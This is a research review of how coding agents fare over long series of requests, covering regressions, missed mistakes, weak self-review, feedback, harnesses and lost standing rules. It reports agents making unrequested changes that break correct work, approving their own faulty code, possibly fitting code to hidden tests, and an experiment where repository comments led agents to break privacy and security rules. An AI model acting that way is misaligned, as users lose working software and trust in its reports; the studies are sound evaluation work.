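In these experiments, the measured properties of an agent's earlier code did little to predict or explain its later failures, which counts against the deterioration account. Erosion hardly predicted failure at the next checkpoint in SlopCodeBench, and complexity and length did not explain the failures in CodeThread. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size, its complexity and how many other parts of the program depended on it. None predicted when an agent would fail on its own code but succeed on the developers'. Agents do write more tangled code than people, but nobody has shown that this makes their next change fail.

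The experiments differ on whether agent code that passes its tests is a worse base for later work. The average loss on the next task was about 5.5 points in CodeThread and 1.1 points in SWE-Maintain. Cuadron and Gupta found differences between −3.6 and +0.8 points for checked code, depending on the model.

One likely reason is that the earlier and later tasks were more closely related in CodeThread. There, the agent rewrites functions that matter for the next issue, so any small difference in their behavior is likely to affect the work on that issue. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks had nothing to do with the earlier ones, so an agent's untested mistakes could easily have no effect on them. CodeThread also used older models and included larger tasks, and its biggest losses were on SWE-Bench Pro, where changes often span several files.

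Working on the same functions twice isn't harmful in itself. In SWE-Maintain, agents more often succeeded only on their own code when their earlier change had already reached functions the next task needed. This analysis was exploratory and rested on 53 such successes, but it suggests that the effect depends on whether the earlier change was right.

One case from SWE-Maintain does look like code debt. A library that reads schedules for the Unix tool cron had to work under Python 3. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file. The agent, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, changed only the lines the request exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. At the third task, newer code from the project's history relied on the shared names, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. The narrow fix was harder to build on, but the comparison is somewhat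 unfair because the developers had written the newer code to fit their own solution.

SWE-Maintain is also too short to rule out slow deterioration. Its agents build on at most two of their own changes, most of them small, whereas SlopCodeBench agents may extend a program seven times with new sets of features. A decisive test would repair every failure during a project as long as SlopCodeBench's, then compare the final code with well-designed human code that behaves the same. For now, inherited failures are the better-supported explanation for short series of changes, and the effect of years of agent edits is unknown.

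Code debt could also show up as extra work rather than failure. In SWE-Maintain, when agents succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own code, a difference that could be due to chance. In SlopCodeBench, the cost per checkpoint more than doubled over the course of a problem, but the programs were also growing. None of these experiments asked people to build on agents' code, and a person reviewing a main function with a complexity of 92 may have much more trouble with it than an agent would.

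## Whether agents notice what they broke

A broken requirement does lasting damage only if nobody notices it. BOBA-Bench (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026) tests how well agents do when nobody else checks their work.

### Twenty requests and no feedback

BOBA-Bench has 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request covers a stretch of history in which the developers changed both the code and its tests. A language model wrote the requests from those tests without seeing the developers' code. Cuadron and Gupta kept only chains in which the developers' own changes passed every hidden test at every step.

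The agent starts from the developers' code and then builds on its own earlier changes. After each request, the grader runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, except tests of behavior that the developers later replaced. The next request arrives in a new conversation, whether or not the tests pass.

Ten models attempted every chain eight times. On average, 51% of attempts ended with code that passed every test still in force. Only 39% got there without missing a request or breaking a working test along the way. Six of the models show the range:

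| Model | Everything works at the end | Nothing failed along the way | A working test broke | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 66.2% |

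### Two success rates for single requests

Cuadron and Gupta report that agents complete 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 66–84% of the individual requests in the chains. The lower figures include failures carried over from earlier requests, because a request counts as completed only if its own tests pass, nothing that worked before has broken, and every requirement missed earlier now works. One unrepaired break at request 3 therefore makes all 17 later requests count as failures.

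While everything in a chain still works, agents fail only 3–6% of requests, depending on the model, which is consistent with the 95% figure. Across all 55,545 graded requests, agents introduced a new failure in 8.6%. In another 18.3%, they carried over an old failure without adding a new one.

If each request succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which is close to the 39% of attempts in which nothing failed. For each model, a constant failure rate predicts the share of unbroken chains to within three percentage points, so most of the decline can be explained without assuming that, for example, the code becomes more tangled. Performance may still deteriorate somewhat, since every model failed at least as often in the last five requests as in the first five, and GPT-6 Astra's failure rate doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. The chains that last that long are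 also probably easier, which would hide part of any rise in the failure rate.

More attempts succeed by the final measure because it doesn't count a failure that the agent later repairs. In the lkml case, where Claude Fable 5 put an unwanted colon back at request 4, the affected tests passed again after request 7 and the final code was correct. Of the 1,697 chains that broke at some point during the models' first attempts, 360 were fully working at the end. Only 27% of the tests that failed ever passed again, usually within one or two requests. Some of those repairs may be side effects of a later edit, so 27% may overstate how often agents notice an old mistake.

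Success also depends heavily on a few difficult requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% if failures were random. Models would also fail at the same request if its hidden test checked for more than the request asked for, and this probably explains some of the shared failures.

### What a missed mistake costs the next request

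Cuadron and Gupta tested agents on the same request with different starting code. In the "verified agent code" condition, an agent had retried each earlier request until its code passed the hidden tests. The ten models completed 91–96% of next requests when starting from this code and 93–97% when starting from the developers' code. This agrees with SWE-Maintain's finding that agents do about as well on their own code once it passes the earlier tests. However, the comparison leaves out harder projects. Depending on the model, 40 to 64 of the 140 projects were excluded because the agent never produced enough verified code.

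For unverified code, they took cases in which an agent had failed a request without knowing it, let the agent carry on, and looked only at the next request's own tests. For three models, they also gave the same next requests to the model on the developers' code:

| Model | Next request fails on verified code | Next request fails after one unnoticed mistake | Same requests fail on developers' code |
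|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9% | 30.4% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | – |

Old mistakes make new features fail, and don't merely persist alongside them. The failure rate is 13 to 24 points higher after an unnoticed mistake (first two columns), but part of that gap arises because hard requests tend to come together, so the requests that follow a mistake are harder than average. After adjusting for this, an unnoticed mistake still adds 9 to 19 points (last column). For Fable 5 the remaining effect could be chance, with a 95% interval from −2 to 20 points, but it is clear for the other two.

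How they do so is less clear. The effect was still 14 to 26 points when the next request didn't touch the code involved in the missed one, so new code relying on the faulty code may not be the whole explanation. The samples are small and the intervals wide, though, so the effect in these cases could be partly noise. Agents on unverified code also continued a long conversation, while agents on the developers' code started a new one. This difference probably doesn't explain much, because none of three models did better when Cuadron and Gupta gave them a new conversation on the same broken code.

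### Most regressions break the agent's own earlier work

Judging by test results alone, 44% of the first failures in a chain included a regression. In the rest, the agent had only failed to carry out a request. Among later failures, the share that included a regression fell to 21%.

For a finer account of causes, Cuadron and Gupta had GPT-5.6 read the records of all 4,787 failures and assign each a label. A second model, Claude Fable 5.1, then reran the doubtful cases. The agent-side causes were:

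- breaking behavior that the request did not ask to change, the most common cause for nine of the ten models and 31% of failures overall;
- acting on an assumption the agent had not checked (19%);
- leaving part of the request undone (18%);
- writing the wrong logic, or correct code that the program never reaches.

These labels are rough. On an earlier sample, two model judges assigned the same label only 55% of the time, and no person has checked the current labels. The share of regressions is more reliable than the other figures because it can be measured from the tests alone, which give 29%.

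When a chain's first failure was a regression, 85% of the time the agent had broken something it built for an earlier request in that chain. The most recent request whose work it broke was typically three requests back, and in over a third of cases it was five or more back. The agent had no memory of that request and had never seen its tests. In 38.5% of first failures, every test for the new request passed and only earlier behavior broke, so a user who tried just the new feature would have found nothing wrong.

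One side experiment suggests that much of this is preventable. When Cuadron and Gupta left the developers' tests for earlier requests in the repository, where the agent could run them, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Both models had been failing only about 5–7% of these requests, so most of the failures disappeared. The agent could also see in the old tests which names and conventions later tests would use, so preventing regressions explains only part of the gain. Still, the result is good evidence that many of these breaks are ordinary regressions in a project with too few tests.

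### Why the agent's own tests don't warn it

The agents ran some test before 97% of submissions, but a passing run did little to predict whether a submission would introduce a new failure. Submissions that followed a passing run did so 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Feng and colleagues saw a related weakness in FeatureLoop, where agents in failed runs often tested a stand-in for the path a user would take.

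The agent's tests usually gave no sign of the fault. But in at least 43 (14%) of a sample of 300 missed requests from earlier runs, the agent had seen output naming a test that later failed in grading, and that test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it. In these cases the agent either misread the evidence or dismissed it, as Fable 5 nearly did in the lkml case before making matters worse.

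When four models wrote tests from the request rather than from the code, the developers' correct code passed only 30–56% of the test suites. An agent that relied on such tests would often change code that was already correct.

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem directly. In each of 291 tasks, an agent receives one written requirement, the repository and an existing implementation that may or may not meet the requirement. The agent writes scenarios, which supply inputs, and checks, which specify what must be true of the result. The researchers then run the checks on a correct implementation, on one that violates the requirement, and on at least one alternative that also satisfies it. The checks are "faithful" if they reject only the implementation that violates the requirement.

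None of the four agents wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. Their checks usually caught the violation, but some also rejected acceptable code, so the agents scored 11 to 22 points lower on faithfulness than on detection. For example, if the booking program is required only to refuse overlaps, a faithful check could try to double-book a room and confirm that the program refuses. Testing for the exact wording of the current error message as well would make the check unfaithful, because another correct program could word it differently.

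The agents had copied such details from the implementation they were testing. When that implementation violated the requirement, their faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 points, because they wrote checks that accepted the violation or rejected correct code. A coding agent testing its own mistaken work faces much the same problem, which helps explain why a passing run is such weak evidence in BOBA-Bench. Zhong and colleagues chose violations that the projects' existing tests had missed, so the 63% is not a general success rate for agent-written tests.

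### Faults the request doesn't mention

Agents might also miss their mistakes because they don't look beyond what the user asked for. For *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 cases in which a developer completed the stated task but introduced a defect that someone fixed later, typically after about three months. Their benchmark, Foresight-SWE, gives an agent only the original task and checks whether its solution avoids the defect.

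Eleven models completed the original task 60.7% of the time on average, but completed it and avoided the defect only 14.8% of the time. One task required changing the order in which a library checked a class's fields and ran a user-supplied function. That function often returned a Python generator, which produces its values only once. In the new order, the library read the generator twice and got nothing the second time. One line of code that stores the values first would fix this, but all eleven models missed the problem.

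Five of the models also attempted the repair with the defect described to them and succeeded 91% of the time. Without the description, they passed only 28% of the tests for the same defects. The conditions aren't identical, since the informed agents had only the defect to deal with, but a difference this large suggests that agents have much more trouble noticing a fault than fixing it. A human developer also missed the defect in every benchmark case, so the result doesn't show that people are better at noticing these defects.

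Agents also often fail to notice errors within a single task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and had people mark the first mistake in each. After that mistake, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never detected the error in 38.5%. Software agents often recovered without recognizing what they had done wrong, because error messages and test results led them to correct their work. Agents operating a computer more often saw that something was wrong but couldn't recover. In BOBA-Bench, agents get no error messages or test results after they submit, and the visible tests often don't cover the fault.

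### Asking another agent to review

A second agent could in principle do the missing check. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with pairs of finished implementations. The same model wrote both implementations in a pair for the same request, but only one was correct. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them, and could write and run its own tests. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

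As reviewers, the Claude and GLM models and Kimi K3 were too lenient, accepting 77–95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models were too strict, rejecting 41–58% of the correct code. Reviewers judged both members of a pair correctly only 4–19% of the time.

Half of the implementations in this test were wrong, which makes the reviewers look more useful than they would be in practice. In the main runs, about 86 of every 1,000 submissions introduced a failure. At the rates measured here, Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, would catch about 20 of those 86 and wrongly reject about 71 of the other 914. GPT-6 Astra would catch about 51 but wrongly reject more than 500.

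The strict models are even worse at reviewing their own work. Each GPT model accepted 68–82% of its own wrong implementations but 37–52% of other models' wrong ones, even though nothing identified the author. Presumably the misunderstanding that produced the code also makes it look right to the model.

Rahman and colleagues tested models on a harder task, finding the first mistake in a run. The best of six leading models found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. A small model they trained on the human labels outperformed all six. Using it to choose among several attempts by the same agent raised success on SWE-bench from 75.6% to 78.0%. The gain is small, but it suggests that general-purpose models are poor reviewers partly because they haven't been trained to review.

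### What one message from outside buys

Even someone who can't read code can often tell that a feature doesn't work, so Cuadron and Gupta tested the minimal feedback such a person could give. After each failed request, they told the agent that verification had failed, without giving details, and allowed it one attempt to repair its work.

Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models and was statistically significant for seven. But the repairs also increased the share of chains in which a passing test started to fail, by 3 to 9 points, because an agent that knows only that something is wrong may change code that already worked.

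The message helps because it leads agents to repair some mistakes before building on them. In runs that kept one conversation going, agents repaired 29–45% of their missed requests after a single message. After a repair, the next request failed only 3–12% of the time, about as often as on verified code. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of repair, because agents fix the easier mistakes and easier requests tend to follow. But the message itself clearly matters, since a fresh conversation without it brought no improvement.

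Cuadron and Gupta report that, overall, agents fix a tenth to a third of their mistakes after the bare message, and a quarter to a half when it names the failing test. With GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, they also repeated the bare message after every failed repair. The share of mistakes repaired rose from about 30% to 54–59% over eight rounds, with little gain after the fourth. Naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of the bare message.

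*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang et al., 2026) found a much larger benefit from detailed feedback. Its agents build a web server and then handle up to 100 rounds of changes, and a run ends when the agent can't pass all the tests. Running in the OpenCode harness, GLM-5 lasted 4.5 rounds on average with no feedback. With two retries per round, it lasted 10.7 rounds when told only that tests had failed, and 57 when it saw the specific errors. Detailed errors reveal what the hidden tests require, so some of that gain may come from fitting the code to the tests, though the agents' written instructions already contained everything they needed to pass.

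Users sometimes complain about correct code. To measure the effect, Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected some correct submissions from GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on 100 chains. About 98% of the needless repair rounds left the work passing. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the benefit of feedback.

### When repair damages correct code

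An agent that looks for faults on its own initiative can do more harm. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) took short C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests, some correct and some faulty, and repeatedly asked a model to find and fix bugs in each one. The model had no record of its earlier changes.

The models kept identifying nonexistent bugs in correct programs. When limited to one edit per round, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite turned a correct program into a faulty one in 29% of rounds, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 42%. In runs that began with a faulty program, they produced a correct one in only 2.3% and 0.4% of rounds, respectively. Rewriting the whole program did less damage, perhaps because the model could keep the logic consistent. In some runs, the model made a change, undid it and repeated the cycle indefinitely, sometimes alternating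 between a correct program and a broken one.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that tracked whether the model judged code to be buggy. Suppressing this pattern stopped the edits, so every correct program stayed intact but every faulty one went unrepaired.

Both models are small and old, and neither could run the programs it was editing. The damage rates therefore tell us little about current agents. But newer agents show a milder form of the problem in Foresight-SWE, where Patel and colleagues had agents review and revise their own finished work:

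| Model | Original task completed: before review | After review | Task completed and later defect avoided: before review | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 69.8% | 18.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 68.4% | 24.5% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% | 57.1% | 17.0% | 18.4% |

Review helped all three models avoid more of the later defects, but it lowered their completion rates on the original task, by almost 15 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking the agent at the start to think about unstated edge cases gave the two stronger models a better tradeoff. With that prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol both completed the task and avoided the defect 31.6% of the time, and its completion rate fell by only 2 points. Sonnet 5 got worse on both measures.

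These losses seem to conflict with BOBA-Bench, where 98% of needless repairs did no harm. This is probably because a false alarm in BOBA-Bench sent the agent back to one specific request, which it could recheck and leave alone, while an open-ended review encourages it to improve anything that looks doubtful. In one case from the networking library aiohttp, after the prompt about edge cases, Opus 5 correctly anticipated a later fix but also made unrequested cleanup changes that broke the original task.

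### Does a better harness help?

Sobal and colleagues found that a model lasted up to six times as long in its best harness as in its worst. With retries and detailed errors, GLM-5 lasted 57 rounds in OpenCode but only 15.1 in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives the model little more than a command line.

Cuadron and Gupta used mini-SWE-agent for their main runs and then tried four models in three other harnesses, on 58 chains. No combination completed more chains than the same model did in mini-SWE-agent, and some completed fewer. GLM-5.3-Flash's completion rate fell in all three alternatives, by as much as 29 percentage points, and the share of its chains with a broken test rose from 26% to between 36% and 62%.

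Much of the disagreement comes from how the two experiments run. StaminaBench keeps one session going for up to 100 rounds, so the harness must repeatedly condense the conversation and recover from errors. Several harnesses failed to do this. OpenCode stopped with an error when a model called a tool while the conversation was being condensed. OpenHands mistook repeated messages for an endless loop, and the resulting error made the rest of the session unusable, ending 13 of GLM-5's 20 runs. Some agents accidentally shut down their own harness while trying to restart the server. BOBA-Bench opens a new conversation for every request, so these faults have less chance to build up.

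Feedback also matters. In StaminaBench, mini-SWE-agent was the best harness for both GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 when agents got no feedback, with 6.2 rounds to OpenCode's 4.5 on GLM-5. OpenCode did better only when agents could see test errors and retry. The two studies therefore agree that a more elaborate harness doesn't help without outside feedback, which is the condition where they are most alike. They also tested different models, and StaminaBench used only open-weight models that newer ones have since replaced.

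A good harness avoids crashes and lost conversations, which can keep a model from doing work it is capable of. But it can't alert the model that the code no longer enforces the overlap rule unless it tests that rule. Neither study tested a harness that keeps a test for every past request and reruns them all before the agent submits. BOBA-Bench's experiment with visible tests suggests that this would help more than switching between existing harnesses.

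## Whether agents lose earlier instructions

Some requirements are standing rules rather than features. A user writes "never use floating point for money" once and expects the agent to follow it in every later edit. Floating point represents most decimal fractions only approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, and such errors can eventually make an invoice wrong by a cent. Programmers avoid this by storing prices as whole cents. If an agent later switches back to floating point, ordinary tests may still pass, because a cart with items at $5 and $10 gives the right total either way.

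An agent can lose such a rule in three ways:

- The rule is no longer in the prompt, because the user has started a new conversation or compaction has dropped the rule from the old one.
- The rule is still in the prompt but has less influence on what the agent writes.
- A later request displaces the rule. For example, the agent rewrites the cart to add discounts and uses floating point in the new version.

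Saving the rule in a file protects it from compaction, but doesn't help when an agent reads the rule and fails to apply it. Most experiments keep the rule in the prompt throughout, so they provide little evidence of how often compaction removes a rule.

### Does a long conversation weaken a rule?

The claim that prohibitions weaken while positive instructions hold comes from an April 2026 study by Gamage, who ran 12 models through a scripted investigation of a fault in a web application. In the second turn, the model read a policy file with eight rules about how to write its replies. At one of six points between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked it against all eight rules. Each model wrote 30 reports at each point. The conversations stayed far below the models' length limits, so the rules never left the prompt.

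Only four models have results for individual rules. This table gives the percentage of reports that obeyed each rule at turn 5 and at turn 25:

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with "[AUDIT-OK]" | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 | 100 → 100 |
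| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

The study's headline figure, a fall in compliance from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, covers only Mistral and the ban on bullet points. Qwen's compliance with that rule also fell sharply, but most other prohibitions were still followed. Qwen often broke a positive instruction too, leaving the closing tag out of more than half of its reports from the start. The results show that some models follow some rules less as a conversation continues, but they don't establish a general difference between prohibitions and positive instructions.

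The rule that failed most opposed a strong habit, since models tend to use bullet points in long reports. The money rule might be vulnerable for the same reason, because programmers often use floating point for prices, but Gamage tested only formatting rules. Copying may also explain part of the decline. Once a model uses bullet points in one reply, that reply stays in the conversation as an example for the next. An agent could likewise copy the pattern from a single function that stores a price as a float.

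Gamage also tested whether extra text alone causes failures. Adding about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools raised the share of reports that broke at least one rule by 13 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 for Llama 3.3 70B. Neutral descriptions of at least the same length produced 38% of that increase for Gemini and none for Llama. Length alone therefore did little harm in these two older models, and less than text that resembled the task.

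### Does a later request displace a rule?

Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, collected 18 published accounts of people building software with AI. In one, a user named Elgali told the tool to store currency as integers, but the tool dropped the rule when it regenerated the code. Elgali repeated the rule in capital letters. The next version stored currency as integers, but a later one did not. Elgali could read very little of the code, but noticed the problem when fractional values appeared in the running program.

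In four of the 13 accounts that involved generated code, a problem the user had already corrected came back. The accounts were selected, so they can't show how often this happens. Elgali and another user both said the problem came back because the tool lost the correction when it rewrote the code for a different request.

Sato tested this explanation in July 2026 with a four-turn conversation:

1. The user asks for a shopping-cart module.
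2. The user tells the model to store and calculate all money as whole cents.
3. The user asks for a function that lists the three most expensive items.
4. The user asks to see the whole module.

Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 each went through this ten times. Sato excluded two trials with faulty records and one in which the model didn't adopt the rule when told to. In another two, the model said the rule still held but didn't show the code. The model kept the rule in all 15 remaining trials, including seven in which it rewrote the whole module at the third turn. In ten further trials, the third request was to restructure the module. The model had adopted the rule in eight of these, and it kept the rule in all eight.

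Rewriting a file is therefore not enough to make a current model drop a rule. But the sample is too small to rule out an occasional loss. Sato calculates that the true loss rate could be as high as 18% in the main experiment and 31% in the extension. Even a much lower rate would matter over a long project. If an agent had a 3% chance of dropping the rule at each later request, there would be no losses in 15 trials 63% of the time, yet the agent would drop the rule in about 46% of projects with 20 later requests.

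The test also made the rule easy to follow. The rule had a message to itself, the model needed it only two turns later, and the module was a single file of 40 to 100 lines. In the users' accounts, agents could lose an instruction tens or hundreds of turns after receiving it, in projects with many files. Sato's third request gave the model no reason to break the rule. A request for a 7.5% discount would be a harder test, because it produces fractions of a cent. In the room-booking program, the agent lost the overlap rule while rewriting the function that enforced it.

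### Many rules over many turns

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 projects with 5 to 10 requests each. A policy file in the repository sets up to eight rules at the start, and each message can add or replace up to two. Every rule applies until the user replaces it. Some rules are ordinary coding standards, such as indenting with four spaces, and others are arbitrary, such as ending every reply with "meow~".

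All 11 models obeyed fewer rules as the projects went on. In Claude Code, the best model, GLM-5.2, went from obeying 85.8% of rules in the first two turns to 76.1% in turns 9 and 10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.6% to 58.2%. GLM-5.2 obeyed every rule in only 12.7% of turns, partly because an average turn has 13 rules in force. An agent with an independent 80% chance of obeying each rule would obey all 13 only 5.5% of the time.

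The decline in the share of rules obeyed is better evidence of a problem, but forgetting may not explain the whole decline. Only the longer projects reach turns 9 and 10, and some rules get harder to obey as a project grows. For example, if every code file must contain exactly four comment lines, each new file gives the agent another chance to break the rule.

Agents kept obeying rules from the policy file better than rules from the user's messages. This comparison favors the file, because Wen and colleagues never changed the policy-file rules and the two sources contained different rules. In a fairer test on 30 of the projects, they put the same rules in the policy file, in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or in the user's first message. Agents typically obeyed the rules best when they were in the policy file. Shen and colleagues' agents also scored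 higher when the requirements were in a document, so a policy file is a sensible place for a lasting rule.

Agents had more trouble with rules that replaced earlier ones than with new rules. Wen and colleagues suspect that the old rule interferes. If so, the agent is still influenced by an instruction that no longer applies, which is the opposite of forgetting. Reminders could make this worse. A harness that kept repeating "reject overlapping bookings" after request 5 would push the agent to refuse overlaps in shared rooms, where the user now wants them.

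### Is the policy file too long?

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether agents overlook a rule in a long policy file, a common worry among developers. The study used 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. McMillan varied the file's length, the rule's position and the number of files, and in some sessions added a second file with a contradictory rule.

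None of these changes made a detectable difference. Agents added the comment to 60% of functions when the file had 25 lines and 64% when it had 500. The contradictory rule changed the rate by less than half a point. Without a policy file, agents added the comment to none of 1,669 functions, so the file had an effect. But even with it, agents left out the comment about a third of the time.

The odds that the agent would add the required comment fell by 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that added the comment to 70% of functions at one point would add it to about 57% ten functions later. Each session had only one user message, so later requests can't explain the decline.

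Results varied widely between tasks. The odds fell by 17% per function when the agent built an analytics page, but showed no overall decline when it added a login system. The agent was also writing different kinds of functions early and late in a session. In sessions with any omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the agent still marked 55% of later functions. This looks more like inconsistent attention to the rule than forgetting it. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analyzing the data, so confirming it would require a new experiment.

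The rule was also trivial, since it asked for a meaningless comment that had no effect on the program. An agent may take more care over a rule about money, or less over one that requires judgment. The length result applies only to files of up to 500 lines in which the agent had to notice one particular rule.

### Policy files that grow and then lose rules

Policy files also create a maintenance problem. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced individual instructions through the policy files of 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. Maintainers rarely removed instructions one at a time. About two thirds of the removed instructions disappeared in commits that deleted at least three quarters of the file.

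Chakrabarti attributes this to maintainers forgetting why they added each rule. Deleting a rule then seems risky, so they keep them all until someone rewrites the whole file. The rewrite can drop a rule the project still needs, and every later conversation then starts without it.

The proposed remedy is to record the reason for each rule in a comment beside it that the coding agent doesn't see. In the booking program, the comment for request 2 might read "two groups turned up for the same room". A maintainer could then tell that the rule still applies to ordinary rooms but not to rooms that groups are meant to share.

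In a simulation, a model had to discover hidden writing rules from feedback and maintain a list of instructions. After 51 rounds, lists that included the reasons for the instructions were almost the ideal length, while lists without reasons were about three times as long as necessary. The model satisfied 44% of the hidden rules with either kind of list.

Chakrabarti also tried the method on real policy files from 11 repositories:

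| Version of the policy file | Average number of instructions | Instructions obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 111 | 42.1% |
| After the maintainers' own rewrite | 27 | 37.5% |
| Shortened by a model without reasons | 105 | 37.6% |
| Shortened by a model with reasons | 92 | 44.2% |

The 17.7% improvement the paper claims is the last version's gain over the maintainers' rewrite. Its gain over the original file is only 2.1 percentage points. A model reconstructed the reasons from the project's history, so the experiment doesn't show how well reasons work when people write them down at the time.

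In the table, the shortest file had the lowest compliance, which is consistent with McMillan's view that length is not the main problem. Chakrabarti suspects that the rewrites removed instructions that were still needed. The best reason to record why a rule exists is therefore to stop people from deleting it by mistake or keeping it after the reason has gone.

### When the code contradicts the rule

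An agent may follow something it reads in the repository instead of a rule that is still in its prompt. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put a rule in AGENTS.md and gave the agent 12 requests in random order. In some runs, the code contained comments with arguments against the rule. For example, one rule was to export user records without anonymizing them, and the opposing comment was a warning that privacy auditors had forbidden this.

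GPT-5 mini almost always broke that rule when the comments were present and almost never did otherwise. Another rule required it to skip a repeated security check to save time. When the code had comments in favor of the check, its violation rate rose from 0% at the first request to 100% by the ninth. The agents mostly did not follow comments in favor of less privacy or security, although Grok Code Fast 1 followed some that favored more useful data over privacy.

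The experiment covers three small models, with ten runs per condition, and its rules are contrived to force a choice between two values. It is also debatable whether the agent was wrong to follow a notice that appeared to come from auditors. But harmless material can have the same effect. In the lkml case, old tests in the repository led the agent to put back a colon that the user had asked it to remove. A longer memory or a better policy file might not prevent this, because the agent still has to decide which source is out of date.

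### Reminders and automatic checks

Giving agents written rules helps, but they still miss many of a user's preferences. In *TellOnce* (2026), six models satisfied 31.6% of a user's applicable preferences without written rules and 55.0% with the complete list. Supplying only the rules relevant to the task did no better, at 54.0%, so irrelevant rules do not explain the remaining failures.

One option is to repeat a rule during the session. McMillan recommends hooks, small programs that the harness runs at set moments, which could show the agent the rule again before it edits a file. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions every seven to ten turns for some models. Neither study tested its recommendation, so the main evidence for reminders is the finding that agents can become less likely to follow a rule as a session goes on.

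An automatic check is more reliable in principle because it doesn't depend on what the agent remembers. *TellOnce* proposes turning a user's corrections into rules that the harness checks as the agent works. For the money rule, a linter (a program that flags forbidden patterns in code) could reject any use of `float` in the payment files. This would catch most careless mistakes but miss some. For example, dividing a whole number of cents by three in Python produces a floating-point number even though the word `float` never appears.

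Rules without a simple pattern need more elaborate checks, which agents do not yet write reliably. When Zhong and colleagues had agents write checks from a written requirement, the checks missed the violation in 18–35% of tasks and rejected acceptable code in 15–27%. A new check should therefore be tested on both correct and incorrect code before anyone relies on it.

Sato proposes a list of accepted rules that the user controls. Once the user confirmed that the software satisfied a rule, the rule would be added to the list with a check and a record of where it came from. If a later edit broke the rule, the tool would describe the effect the user would see, such as "prices now show fractions of a cent". Sato surveyed 12 tools and prototypes and found none whose documentation described all of these features. Nobody has tested the design, but it would suit users like Elgali, who can recognize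 a wrong price but can't read the code.

### Keeping a record of the project

Agents also need to remember what they learn while working. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds written records to Claude Code. The agent notes its current problem, its decisions and test results, which other files a change might affect, and what remains to be done. The harness condenses these notes into a short brief for the agent. Before certain risky changes, such as altering how other code calls a function, the harness also searches for places that depend on the old version.

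With Claude Sonnet 5, StateHarness raised the share of checks passed for follow-up work (updating related code and documentation) from 87.0% to 95.4% in series of refactoring tasks. The share of series completed rose from 29.4% to 35.3%, but those percentages match 5 and 6 series out of 17, so the gain may be only one series.

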